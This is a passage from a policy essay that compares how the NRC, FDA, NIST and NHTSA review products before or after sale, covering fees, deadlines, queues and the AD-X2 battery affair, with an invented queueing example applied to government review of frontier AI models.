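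The advisory committee raised a different problem, involving the boron in the reactor's water, which absorbs neutrons and helps hold down the chain reaction. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into nearly boron-free water. If enough of that water collected and then surged into the core, the chain reaction could restart after shutdown. NuScale changed the design to improve mixing. The committee then supported certification, but warned that operators could still send diluted water into the core while recovering from an accident.

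Reviewers also questioned whether unstable flow in the steam generators, which turn water into steam for the turbine, could shake and damage their tubes. The NRC certified the reactor in January 2023 without resolving that question, leaving it and two narrower issues for later applicants to settle. NuScale has since moved to a 77-megawatt version, which the NRC approved in May 2025.

### Changes since May 2025

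On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). According to the order, the NRC guards against "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the cost. The order directs the agency to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power in its licensing work, to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and to rewrite its regulations in consultation with White House officials. Congress had already told the NRC in a 2024 law not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, but the order goes further toward giving the regulator a stake in expanding nuclear power, which was the main complaint against the AEC. The legal standard of adequate protection remains in place.

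The NRC's independence from the president has also weakened. A February 2025 order extended White House review of important rules to independent agencies. In June 2025 Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause. In June 2026 the current chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the agency's autonomy, saying "independence does not mean isolation", and argued that rising demand for power requires faster licensing (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

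Some of the proposed rules would change the safety requirements. For 50 years the NRC has expected plants to reduce radiation doses as far as is reasonable, even below the legal limits (ABC News, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, 2026). That policy is based on the assumption that every dose carries some risk, which the executive order calls unscientific. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing the policy with fixed thresholds. It maintains that the change would still provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection (Rowe, *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible*, 2026), so it treats two quite different rules as meeting the same standard.

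In a letter published in September (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked how the NRC was judging whether the new rules would protect people as well as the old ones. They counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations and asked whether anyone had studied their combined effect.

The NRC has also narrowed the advisory committee's work. A rule it announced in November 2026 focuses the committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Democrats in Congress had objected in July to a bill that would limit the committee's reviews, as Patteson (2026) reported in *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*. The boron problem at NuScale would probably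 still count as novel. The danger is that somebody will wrongly class familiar equipment as routine and the committee will not review it. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, happened at a conventional plant.

Another new rule starts hearings on contested issues while the staff are still reviewing the application. The rule does not change the standards for a license, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

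Companies with new types of reactor can now use a set of licensing rules called Part 53. The older rules were developed around large water-cooled plants, whereas Part 53 sets performance criteria for any reactor technology. In May 2026 the NRC proposed another set, Part 57, for very small reactors and others with similar risks.

The Department of Energy has long authorized reactors at its own laboratories without an NRC license. In August 2025 it chose 11 private projects for a pilot program that extends this approach to companies' test reactors, including some outside its laboratories. The first to reach criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction, was Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, which did so at almost no power, according to the department. By July 4, 2026, four of the reactors had reached criticality, according to *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (Patel, 2026).

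Oklo's test reactor in Texas went further. In July, the DOE authorized its startup after a readiness review (World Nuclear News, *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor*, 2026). The reactor reached criticality in August, and the DOE cleared it for unrestricted operation in November (World Nuclear News, *US test reactor cleared for operations*, 2026). The DOE both promotes these projects and decides whether they are safe to run, so for test reactors the government has recombined two roles that Congress separated in 1974.

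A company that wants to sell power commercially still needs an NRC license, but the DOE's decision can now help it get one. The executive order called for the NRC to look only at new risks in designs that the DOE or the military had already tested. The rule that followed in October 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, is stricter. It lets applicants cite an earlier authorization as evidence that safety features work, but they must show how it satisfies NRC requirements and account for any change in design, site or hazards. The NRC says it will still evaluate each commercial project independently, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Temperatures and pressures from a test reactor are measurements, but the authorization to run it was a judgment by an agency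 that wanted the program to succeed. The value of the NRC's independent evaluation will therefore depend on whether its staff reexamine the DOE's reasoning as well as its test data.

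## Fees, deadlines and queues in agencies that approve before sale

Reexamining somebody else's reasoning takes staff time, and the FDA and the NRC both charge companies for it. The FDA charges a flat fee for each application and the NRC bills by the hour, so delay costs an applicant more at the NRC. When a product can't be sold until an agency approves it, a shortage of reviewers also creates a queue, in which useful products wait alongside dangerous ones.

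### The bargain of 1992

In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to approve a new drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017). The FDA's 2005 white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* reports that the agency had too few reviewers and could not afford computers for all of them, and that Americans were getting new AIDS drugs later than patients abroad.

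Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies agreed to pay fees to the FDA. In return, the agency would hire more reviewers and accept target dates for its decisions. The law lets the FDA collect the fees only while Congress keeps its own funding above a set floor, so that fees add to public money instead of replacing it.

The staff working on drug reviews grew from the equivalent of 1,277 full-time employees in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004. Between 1993 and 2003, the median approval time fell from 22.1 months to 13.8 for standard drugs, and from 13.2 months to 6.4 for priority drugs, which could significantly improve on existing treatments. Companies launched 8 percent of new drugs first in the United States before the law, and 50 percent by 2003 and 2004. The money and the target dates were introduced together, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement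 came from each.

For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA now aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months of the filing date and 90 percent of priority applications within 6 months. The filing date is about two months after the company submits the application. Either an approval or a refusal meets the target, and a drug stays off the market if its review runs late.

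Slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025) show that the agency usually meets these targets. Its worst result for new standard drugs between fiscal years 2018 and 2024 was 85 percent on time. It did less well at scheduling meetings with companies that wanted advice. In 2024 it scheduled only 76 percent of the most urgent class on time, against a goal of 90 percent. Companies were requesting about 4,700 meetings a year by then, up from about 3,000 a decade earlier. Some of the old backlog may have moved from applications to meetings.

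The FDA's fee for a drug application with clinical data is $4,600,753 in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. That is slightly less than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, but far more than the first fee, which was about $100,000 in 1993. Companies also pay an annual fee of $416,857 for most brand-name products already on the market. The FDA can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug, and drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt. The share of the drug review program paid for by fees rose from 7 percent in 1993 to 78 percent in 2024.

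### Approvals just before the deadline

Target dates may affect the quality of decisions as well as their speed. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a target date with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14 percent later left the market for safety reasons or received a new boxed warning, the strongest warning a label can carry. The figure for the other drugs was 3 percent.

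The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. In the corrected data for 1993 to 2005, 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs had serious safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The correction narrowed the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few can change the result considerably.

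In a later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the chance of approval in each month for drugs still under review. For priority drugs after 1992, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month, when the target fell due, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. For standard drugs, the chance peaked at 12 months while that was the target, and the peak moved to 10 months when the target did. This is strong evidence that the deadlines changed the timing of approvals.

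The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure depends on very few drugs. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers short of time skimp on the final stage, when they settle the label's warnings and the risk-management plans.

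Another explanation is that drugs with awkward evidence take longer to review. They would then be more likely to reach the deadline, and more likely to cause trouble later, even if nobody rushed. The 2012 study tried to allow for this by controlling for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. It also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs from before 1992 that had spent a similar time under review, and reported that the pattern held. But the FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reanalyzed the question with what they considered clean data and better controls, and found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

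*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (*JAMA*, 2017), by a different team, supports Carpenter's finding. It covered 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 through 2010, of which 32 percent had a later safety event, such as a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an official safety notice. Events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved near a deadline (95 percent confidence interval, 1.19 to 3.05). But products that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, so speed alone can't be the problem. The fast reviews probably included many easy cases, which makes it more plausible that the near-deadline group included many hard ones.

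Reviewers may also rush for reasons unrelated to the law's targets. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found that approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges are linked to more hospitalizations and deaths. The same pattern appears in Europe and Asia, before different holidays. The researchers attribute the surges to reviewers finishing pending work before time off (NBER, *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs*, 2020). If they are right, abolishing the formal deadlines would not remove all the pressure to rush.

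Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, model mathematically how a deadline could cause errors. In their model, a regulator watches evidence about a product accumulate and approves the product once that looks better than waiting for more. A deadline adds a bonus for approving by a certain date, so the regulator accepts weaker evidence as that date approaches. Average review times fall and wrong approvals increase, sometimes exponentially with the size of the bonus. Review times can also become more variable, although companies wanted deadlines partly to make them predictable. The model's bonus is only for approval, whereas the FDA can also meet its target by refusing a drug.

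None of these studies weighs the harm from rushed approvals against the benefit of shorter waits. Depending on the drug, getting it to patients eight months sooner may save more people than are injured because a warning occasionally comes late.

### Does the FDA work for the companies that pay it?

Critics worry that user fees could lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. They point out that the FDA would have to lay off many of its reviewers if the fees stopped, and that Congress must renew the fee program every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the money will pay for. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites earlier research that attributes growing industry influence and weaker standards of evidence to these negotiations.

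The negotiations take place in private. The FDA holds separate meetings for patients, consumer groups and other outsiders, but Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, found that 45 of the 54 attendees they checked from the latest completed round had ties to the drug industry. Many were patient groups, which may want faster approvals for their own reasons, so a tie doesn't prove that a company told anyone what to say. Still, few of those checked were independent of the industry that the FDA negotiates with in private.

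The biotechnology trade association BIO replies in *PDUFA at a Glance* (2026) that companies pay for a review, not an approval. The fee system supports this, because the FDA sets each year's fees to raise a target amount. One more approval spreads that amount over more products and adds little to the agency's revenue. According to the FDA white paper, reviewers generally don't know what any particular company has paid.

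The white paper also argues that standards held steady, citing the share of priority drugs approved on the first attempt, which changed very little while reviews got faster. But the share of reviewed drugs that eventually won approval rose from 60 percent in the early 1990s to 80 percent by 2000, according to a review for emergency physicians, *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. The FDA attributes the rise to companies getting better at fixing the problems reviewers had found. More advice from the agency could have raised the approval rate, but so could greater leniency on the second attempt, and approval rates alone can't distinguish the two.

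FDA officials say the fee negotiations cover staff, procedures and timetables, and not policy. But policy is hard to keep out. The current agreement contains more than 250 commitments besides the review targets, including programs to develop new endpoints for rare diseases and to make data from ordinary medical care more acceptable as evidence. Such programs influence what companies will have to prove. Industry seems more likely to gain influence through them than through a reviewer who approves a bad drug to protect the budget. This matters for AI because one proposal would have AI companies fund the body that writes their standards.

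The current fee program expires at the end of September 2027. In August 2026 the FDA published a draft agreement for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, which would mostly keep the existing review targets, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that the draft would also let the agency extend a target date once at its own discretion. Reviewers with unresolved doubts could then take more time instead of rushing a decision or refusing approval. At a meeting in April, consumer advocates raised concerns about transparency and asked for independent researchers to have access to data, according to FDA minutes (2026). Public comments closed in October. The agency must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*,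 and Congress must then pass a law to continue the fees.

### Paying the NRC by the hour

The NRC depends on industry money even more than the FDA does. A 2019 law requires it to recover nearly all of its budget, excluding certain activities, from the companies it regulates. Owners of operating reactors pay annual fees, and applicants pay by the hour for staff time on their cases. The standard rate was $318 an hour in fiscal year 2025. A 2024 law lowered the rate for advanced reactor applicants, who have paid $148 an hour since October 2025.

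Hourly billing has the advantage of charging more to review a complicated design than a simple one. But applicants can't know the total in advance, and they pay for every extra question, even unnecessary ones. The NRC's review of NuScale's first small reactor cost the company roughly $70 million, about 15 times the FDA's current fee for a drug. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing the application, so the hourly charges were a modest part of the cost of getting approval.

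The NRC staff's technical review of NuScale's first design took about 41 months from the acceptance of the application in March 2017, which was close to the planned schedule. Formal certification took another 29 months. The review of NuScale's larger version took less than two years. The staff already knew the basic design by then, and the company had learned what the staff would ask.

The executive order of May 2025 sets an 18-month limit on reactor decisions and calls for caps on the NRC's hourly fees to enforce it. With a cap, the NRC could not charge the applicant for time beyond a fixed amount. This gives managers a reason to finish promptly, but if staff keep working past the cap, other licensees or Congress must pay for the extra hours.

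Early results on speed are encouraging but come from few cases. In December 2025 the staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application and nine months ahead of the original schedule. The commissioners issued the construction permit in March 2026, so the whole process took nearly 22 months. The company still needs a separate license to operate the plant. Nobody can yet tell whether faster reviews miss more hazards, because serious reactor accidents are too rare to reveal a difference within a few years.

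### A queue of AI models

Suppose a government agency has to review frontier AI models before their developers release them. Developers submit 20 models a year at random times, and a single team reviews them in order of arrival. Review times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days, so most reviews are shorter than average and a few are very long. All these numbers are invented.

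The reviews require 20 × 30, or 600, days of a team's time each year. One team has only 365 days, so it would fall further behind every year. Two teams have 730 days between them, which looks like enough. They would be busy 600/730, or 82.19 percent, of the time. For two teams, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts as

30 × ρ² / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the share of time the teams are busy. With ρ = 0.8219, this is 30 × 0.6755 / 0.3245, or about 62 days. The average model would wait twice as long for a team as the team then spends on it.

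| Teams | Share of time busy | Share of models that must wait | Average wait | Average wait with 22 models a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 74% | 62 days | 134 days |
| 3 | 55% | 29% | 6 days | 9 days |
| 4 | 41% | 10% | 1 day | 2 days |

A third team cuts the average wait by 90 percent, because two teams have so little spare capacity that they take a long time to clear the backlog from one busy month. If no models arrive in March, the teams can't use that time to review the five that arrive in April. Two more models a year, an increase of 10 percent, more than double the average wait with two teams but add only about three days with three. Real waits could be longer than these, because AI companies often release models in clusters as they respond to one another.

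Spare capacity is hard to defend in a budget. Three teams would have no model to review 45 percent of the time, and a legislator looking for savings might reasonably ask why the agency needs all of them. The teams could spend that time developing better tests or checking models already on the market, provided they can drop that work when a new model arrives.

Governments may prefer to set a time limit, such as the 30-day window that the United States adopted in 2026 for government access to certain AI models. In the example, 37 percent of reviews need more than 30 days. If teams had to stop at day 30, the average review would last 19 days, and two teams could keep the average wait to roughly 5 days. The limit would shorten the queue about as much as hiring a third team, without the cost. But all the time saved would come from cutting short the longest reviews, which are likely to involve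 the models that reviewers had the most questions about.

Carpenter and Grimmer's model gives a way to estimate what the lost time is worth. In their equations, a reviewer's remaining uncertainty about a product's quality, measured as a variance, is

V = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²),

where s is the uncertainty at the start, t is the time spent on the review and σ² is the amount of noise in the evidence. Suppose that 30 days of testing teaches reviewers as much as they knew at the outset. The uncertainty then falls to a half of its original level after 30 days, a third after 60 and a quarter after 90. Stopping a 90-day review at day 30 would leave twice as much uncertainty as finishing it. The formula also assumes that evidence arrives steadily, which is generous to short reviews. A laboratory trial with novices may produce no usable result until it ends, so a team with 30 days might have to rely on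 written questions instead.

The FDA's targets are looser, because one application in ten may run late. To finish 90 percent of the reviews in this example on time, an agency would need to allow 69 days for each, not counting the wait before it starts. A 30-day clock that started at submission would often run out before the review began, because with two teams and no limit, about half of the models would wait more than 30 days.

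Finally, the rule has to specify what happens if the agency misses the 30-day deadline. When the FDA hasn't decided in time, a new drug stays off the market, but a first human trial may begin. If an AI model could go on sale once the deadline passed, an understaffed agency would let some models through without a proper review. If the developer had to keep waiting, understaffing would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

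## NIST: measurement without the power to regulate

In most of its work, NIST, the US measurement institute, can't keep a product off the market. Deadlines matter less there than at an agency that approves products, because a slow test doesn't hold up a sale. NIST's results affect a company when somebody with legal power relies on them, and that has twice given NIST more power than a laboratory is supposed to have.

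### Calibration and traceability

Metrology is the science of measurement, and a metrology institute maintains the units a country measures in. Governments agree internationally on how the units are defined. The institute turns those definitions into reference standards, such as a precisely made weight or a device that produces a known voltage, and calibrates other people's instruments by comparing them with the standards. It then reports how far each instrument's reading was from the reference value, along with the uncertainty, which is how much doubt remains.

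NIST can't calibrate every instrument in the country, so it relies on a chain of calibrations. An instrument company sends its best standard to NIST, which calibrates it and returns it with a report. The company uses that standard to calibrate a working standard, which it then uses to calibrate its customers' instruments. Under the definition NIST has adopted, a result is traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" connects it to the reference. Each step adds some uncertainty. NIST does not vouch for calibrations further down the chain, and its *GMP 13 Ensuring Traceability* (2019) warns that a NIST test number is not evidence that someone else's measurement is traceable.

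For example, an inspector tests a gasoline pump with a prover, a metal vessel that usually holds five gallons (1,155 cubic inches) and has a scale on its neck. According to NIST, a pump in use is allowed to be off by up to 1 cubic inch plus 1 more for each gallon, or 6 in a five-gallon test. A newly installed pump is allowed only 3. The other numbers in this example are invented.

A state laboratory calibrates the prover and finds that it holds 1,155.5 cubic inches at its five-gallon mark, with an uncertainty of 0.3. The inspector runs the pump until the display shows five gallons, and the gasoline stops 5.0 cubic inches below the mark. The pump has delivered 1,155.5 − 5.0, or 1,150.5 cubic inches, which is 4.5 too few. Reading the scale adds an uncertainty of 0.5, and temperature and leftover drops add 0.4. If these errors are independent, they combine as

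√(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.4²) = √0.50 ≈ 0.7.

The true shortfall is therefore probably between 3.8 and 5.2 cubic inches. With this measurement, a pump in use would pass but a new one would fail, because the people who wrote the rule set a stricter limit for new pumps. If the measured shortfall had been 5.8, the likely range would be 5.1 to 6.5, which includes the limit for pumps in use. The regulator would then need a rule for whether to pass the pump despite the uncertainty, which calibration could not provide.

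### How the states give the rules force

The tolerances for pumps are in Handbook 44, the NIST rules that states also adopt for scales. NIST's *Uniformity of Laws and Regulations* (2026) lists what 53 jurisdictions (the states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands) had done with the rules by November 2025. Thirty-four adopted each year's update automatically, 18 used an earlier edition, and North Dakota had its own rule. Once a state adopts the rules, its inspectors can reject a pump under state law, and a station owner who objects has to take the dispute to the state.

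Other model rules have had less success. Only Iowa had adopted one on e-commerce, according to the same table.

### The battery additive AD-X2

NIST used to be called the National Bureau of Standards. Besides calibrating instruments, the Bureau tested products for agencies with legal powers, mainly the Federal Trade Commission, which acted against misleading advertisements, and the Post Office, which acted against mail fraud. In 1952 this work cost $25,000, or 0.05 percent of the Bureau's budget, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history. The Bureau's policy was not to endorse or condemn any brand by name.

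The policy was hard to maintain. In 1942 the Bureau tested a waterproofing paint called Aquella and rated two of four test walls "excellent" in a report it marked confidential. After longer exposure, it rated three walls "good" and one "poor". A New York City board published the first report in full and approved the paint in 1944. The Bureau had not approved the paint itself, but a result it had already replaced helped get the paint approved.

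The trouble over AD-X2, a battery additive, was far worse. When a lead-acid car battery runs down, fine crystals of lead sulfate form on its plates, and charging turns them back into active material. If the battery stands uncharged for a long time, the crystals grow and harden, making the battery difficult to charge. Slow charging can often revive it. Since the 1910s, companies had sold powders and liquids that supposedly did the same. The Bureau had tested these additives since 1919 without finding one that helped, and in 1931 it issued a circular that dismissed them as a class.

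Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, began selling AD-X2 in the late 1940s. It was a mixture of sodium sulfate (Glauber's salt) and magnesium sulfate (Epsom salt), but Ritchie had many satisfied customers and a distinguished chemist, Merle Randall, as his consultant. He wanted the Bureau to exempt AD-X2 from its circular, arguing that it had never tested the product. The Bureau tested it quietly in 1949 and found no benefit. In 1950, against its policy, it let a private group, the National Better Business Bureau, publish the result with the brand's name. After the Bureau issued a fuller report on additives in January 1951, Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 by the end of the year. He organized his distributors to complain to Congress, and 28 senators wrote to the Bureau.

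In 1952 Allen Astin, a physicist who became the Bureau's director in this period, tried to end the argument with a test whose procedure he had worked out with Ritchie. The staff put AD-X2 in half of the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which. A panel that included Ritchie's people then inspected the plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Ritchie rejected the result, calling the Bureau's version a "ruinous deviation" from his procedure. The two sides had discussed when to replace some of the acid with water, and Astin believed they had settled it, but nobody had put the settlement in writing.

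That December, a Senate committee on small business announced that tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had shown AD-X2 to be valuable. The MIT report had not concluded this. The tests had found some effects in very dilute acid, which occurs only in a nearly flat battery. The Bureau repeated the work and could confirm one effect out of eight, smaller bubbles from treated cells during charging. An ordinary mixture of the two salts had the same effect.

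The Post Office had meanwhile held a fraud hearing, which Ritchie did not attend, and in February 1953 it began stamping his mail "Fraudulent" and returning it to the senders. It suspended the order within days at the request of Sinclair Weeks, the new Secretary of Commerce, whose department included the Bureau. Weeks had been a director of a company that believed AD-X2 had saved it from replacing an expensive battery. In March one of his assistant secretaries told Astin to resign. Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau had not been objective enough, because it ignored "the play of the market place".

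The American Physical Society and the Federation of American Scientists quickly protested, and as many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to quit, including people working on guided missiles. Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed in the meantime. On April 17, a day before the resignation was due to take effect, Weeks agreed to let Astin stay during the review. He reinstated Astin permanently in August. The Academy's committee reported in October that the Bureau's battery testing was "excellent" and that the evidence was adequate to support the view that AD-X2 was worthless.

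Ritchie stayed in business anyway. The Post Office canceled the fraud order in August 1953 because it lacked proof that he meant to deceive anyone. The Federal Trade Commission held hearings in 13 cities, where users praised AD-X2, and dismissed its complaint in 1956. It did not succeed against him until 1960, after he advertised the product as government approved.

Many customers may have liked the useless powder because its package also contained instructions to clean the battery's terminals and charge it slowly, which is good advice with or without the powder. Astin kept explaining that a testimonial means little unless somebody has treated similar batteries in the same way but left out the additive, but the senators were unconvinced. The historian Martin (2025) points out that the Bureau's case rested on statistical methods that were then new and hard to explain, and on laboratory tests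 much shorter than a battery's life. The Bureau eventually had results from a long test in ordinary service. In 1953 it had treated three of six batteries in its own power supply, and ten and a half years later the treated ones had, on average, 3.5 percent of the capacity of the others. Three batteries are too few to prove that AD-X2 did harm, but the test gave no sign that it helped.

### Why a laboratory with no power became a target

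At the Senate hearings, Senator Homer Ferguson suggested to Astin that the Bureau could "regulate pretty well through the Post Office fraud order". Astin replied that the Bureau only gave technical help, and that the other agencies "are doing the regulating, not us". Astin was legally correct, but Ferguson had a point, because a circular had reduced Ritchie's sales before any regulator acted. Weeks similarly complained that a mistake by the Bureau could ruin a small company that couldn't afford to fight it. NIST concedes that he described the Bureau's influence fairly accurately.

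Ritchie could contest the Post Office's fraud order at a hearing and then in court, much as a drug company can contest a refusal, but he had no procedure for appealing a laboratory report. He appealed instead to politicians, who could easily put pressure on the Bureau's director because he served at the pleasure of the president, in a department whose secretary had promised to create a better climate for business.

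Astin kept his job because the government needed the Bureau's missile engineers and Weeks needed the Academy's cooperation, and both groups supported Astin. Martin calls the outcome a political and institutional victory, which scientists did not win by persuading officials about batteries. The affair did later drive the Bureau to give up testing commercial products, the work that had caused the conflict. NIST is still part of the Commerce Department, and it houses CAISI, the government's AI testing center.

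The outcome also depended on who had the burden of proof. The government had to show that Ritchie was deceiving people, and conflicting testimony was enough to defeat its case, so AD-X2 stayed on sale. Under the rule for new drugs, the same conflict would have counted against the seller.

### Cryptographic modules

NIST can block some sales to federal agencies through one program, which validates cryptographic modules. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the secret keys in products such as phones, disk drives and network equipment. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use modules that have passed validation. NIST runs the program jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the current standard is FIPS 140-3.

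The vendor hires an accredited private laboratory to test the module. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, the laboratory then submits its documents with a signed letter recommending validation. After a quick check for problems, government reviewers study the submission and send comments, which the laboratory answers, sometimes with more testing. Once the reviewers are satisfied, they issue a certificate. Private laboratories therefore do the measuring, while NIST, though a measurement institute, sets the standard and helps judge whether a module meets it.

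NIST doesn't forbid anyone to sell an unvalidated module, and private buyers may ignore the certificate. The program's power comes from the separate rule about what agencies may use. That power grew in September 2026, when certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, stopped being valid for new federal purchases. Gervis (2025) had warned vendors about this change in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* According to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, getting a new certificate traditionally takes 18 to 30 months. Both sources are companies that sell products in this market, but the public records also show long delays.

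In September 2025 the program had 236 modules in process and perhaps 15 people to handle them, according to slides from a testing laboratory (Lawlor, 2025). It had issued seven validations in August and September, and at that pace would have needed more than five years to clear the list. Most of the delay was waiting time, as in the earlier example of a queue of AI models. An Amazon security module that joined the list by May 2025 waited 329 days for a review that took 25, according to the dates in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Answering comments took another 23 days.

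The program has tried several remedies. In February 2024 it allowed provisional validation of modules submitted before that year, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. Lawlor says this did little to shorten the process. In October 2025 the program planned narrower reviews for some modules, such as software at the lowest of the standard's four security levels, and aimed to eliminate the queue by mid-2026. atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* (2026) describes how NIST is also automating parts of the process with help from laboratories and vendors.

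The backlog has recently shrunk. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 244 modules in late July 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and 181 by November 30. Of the 172 whose status it gave, only 13 were waiting for a reviewer, nine of them for less than five weeks. Nearly 70 were under review. About 50 were back with the laboratories to answer comments, so more reviewers would not help them much.

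Shorter reviews may let more mistakes through, and the number of modules on a list can't show whether they do. A better check would be to fully review a sample of the modules that had a narrow review and count the faults the narrow review missed.

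## Cars: self-certification in the United States, prior approval in Europe

The US regulator, NHTSA, relies on self-certification, while the European Union requires type approval. Many companies sell similar cars in both markets, so cars allow a closer comparison of the two approaches than most products do.

### The 1966 Act and the maker's certificate

In the mid-1960s nearly 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, and car makers largely set their own safety standards. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) made the public angry at the industry. The next year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the government to write standards for new vehicles and required car makers to certify that they had met them.

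The standards specify how a car must perform and mostly leave the design to the maker. One of them limits how far a frontal crash at up to 35 miles per hour may compress the chest of a belted dummy. There were more than 60 standards when NHTSA (2020) published a notice on what certification requires. A maker must take "reasonable care" before it certifies a car, but it may rely on simulations or engineering analysis instead of running the government's tests. If the car later fails NHTSA's test, a maker that took reasonable care may avoid a fine but not a recall. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) puts the maximum fine at $27,168 per violation, and each car can count as a separate violation.

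Self-certification works less well for designs that the standards did not anticipate. For example, NHTSA tests stability control with a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern, so it cannot run the test on a car without a steering wheel. In 2016 the agency told Google that a maker could not certify a car that NHTSA had no means of testing. In 2020 it withdrew that position and said that a maker could certify such a car if it acted in good faith. NHTSA later investigated whether the robotaxi company Zoox had properly certified its vehicles, which lack manual controls. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the agency closed the investigation in August 2025 and exempted the company from some standards. An exemption requires permission in advance, so the most unusual American cars now go through something closer to premarket approval.

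### Few tests and many recalls

NHTSA tests very few cars. According to its *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics*, it ran 118 vehicle tests and 373 tests of equipment such as tires and child seats between April 2024 and March 2025. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so the agency runs roughly one vehicle test for every 135,000 sold. Undated NHTSA slides give higher annual figures of 230 vehicle tests and 800 equipment tests. The agency chooses models and standards by risk, which makes each test more useful than a random one, but it can't test most models against most standards.

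Testing on this scale would not deter much cheating by itself. As an invented example, suppose a maker could save $100 a car on 200,000 cars by fitting a part that fails a standard, and a recall would cost $500 a car. The maker would save $20 million and risk losing $100 million. If only NHTSA's tests could expose the fault, and they had a 2 percent chance of doing so, the expected loss would be $2 million and cheating would be profitable. Cheating becomes unprofitable only when the chance of discovery exceeds 20 percent. Most of that chance has to come from other people, such as injured drivers who sue, employees who talk and owners who complain. Owners sent the agency about 76,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, according to NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*.

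Complaints matter because NHTSA can seek the recall of a car that meets every standard but has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. When complaints point to a common fault, investigators ask the maker for its records and may examine or test the part. If the investigators find a serious problem, the maker usually agrees to a recall. If it refuses, NHTSA can order one, but the maker can fight the order in court, where the government must prove the defect exists.

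Makers recalled 29.3 million vehicles through 891 recalls in 2025, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). Of these recalls, 242 were for violations of the standards and 649 were for defects. Nearly three-quarters therefore depended on somebody's judgment that a risk was unreasonable, even though Congress insisted on objective standards.

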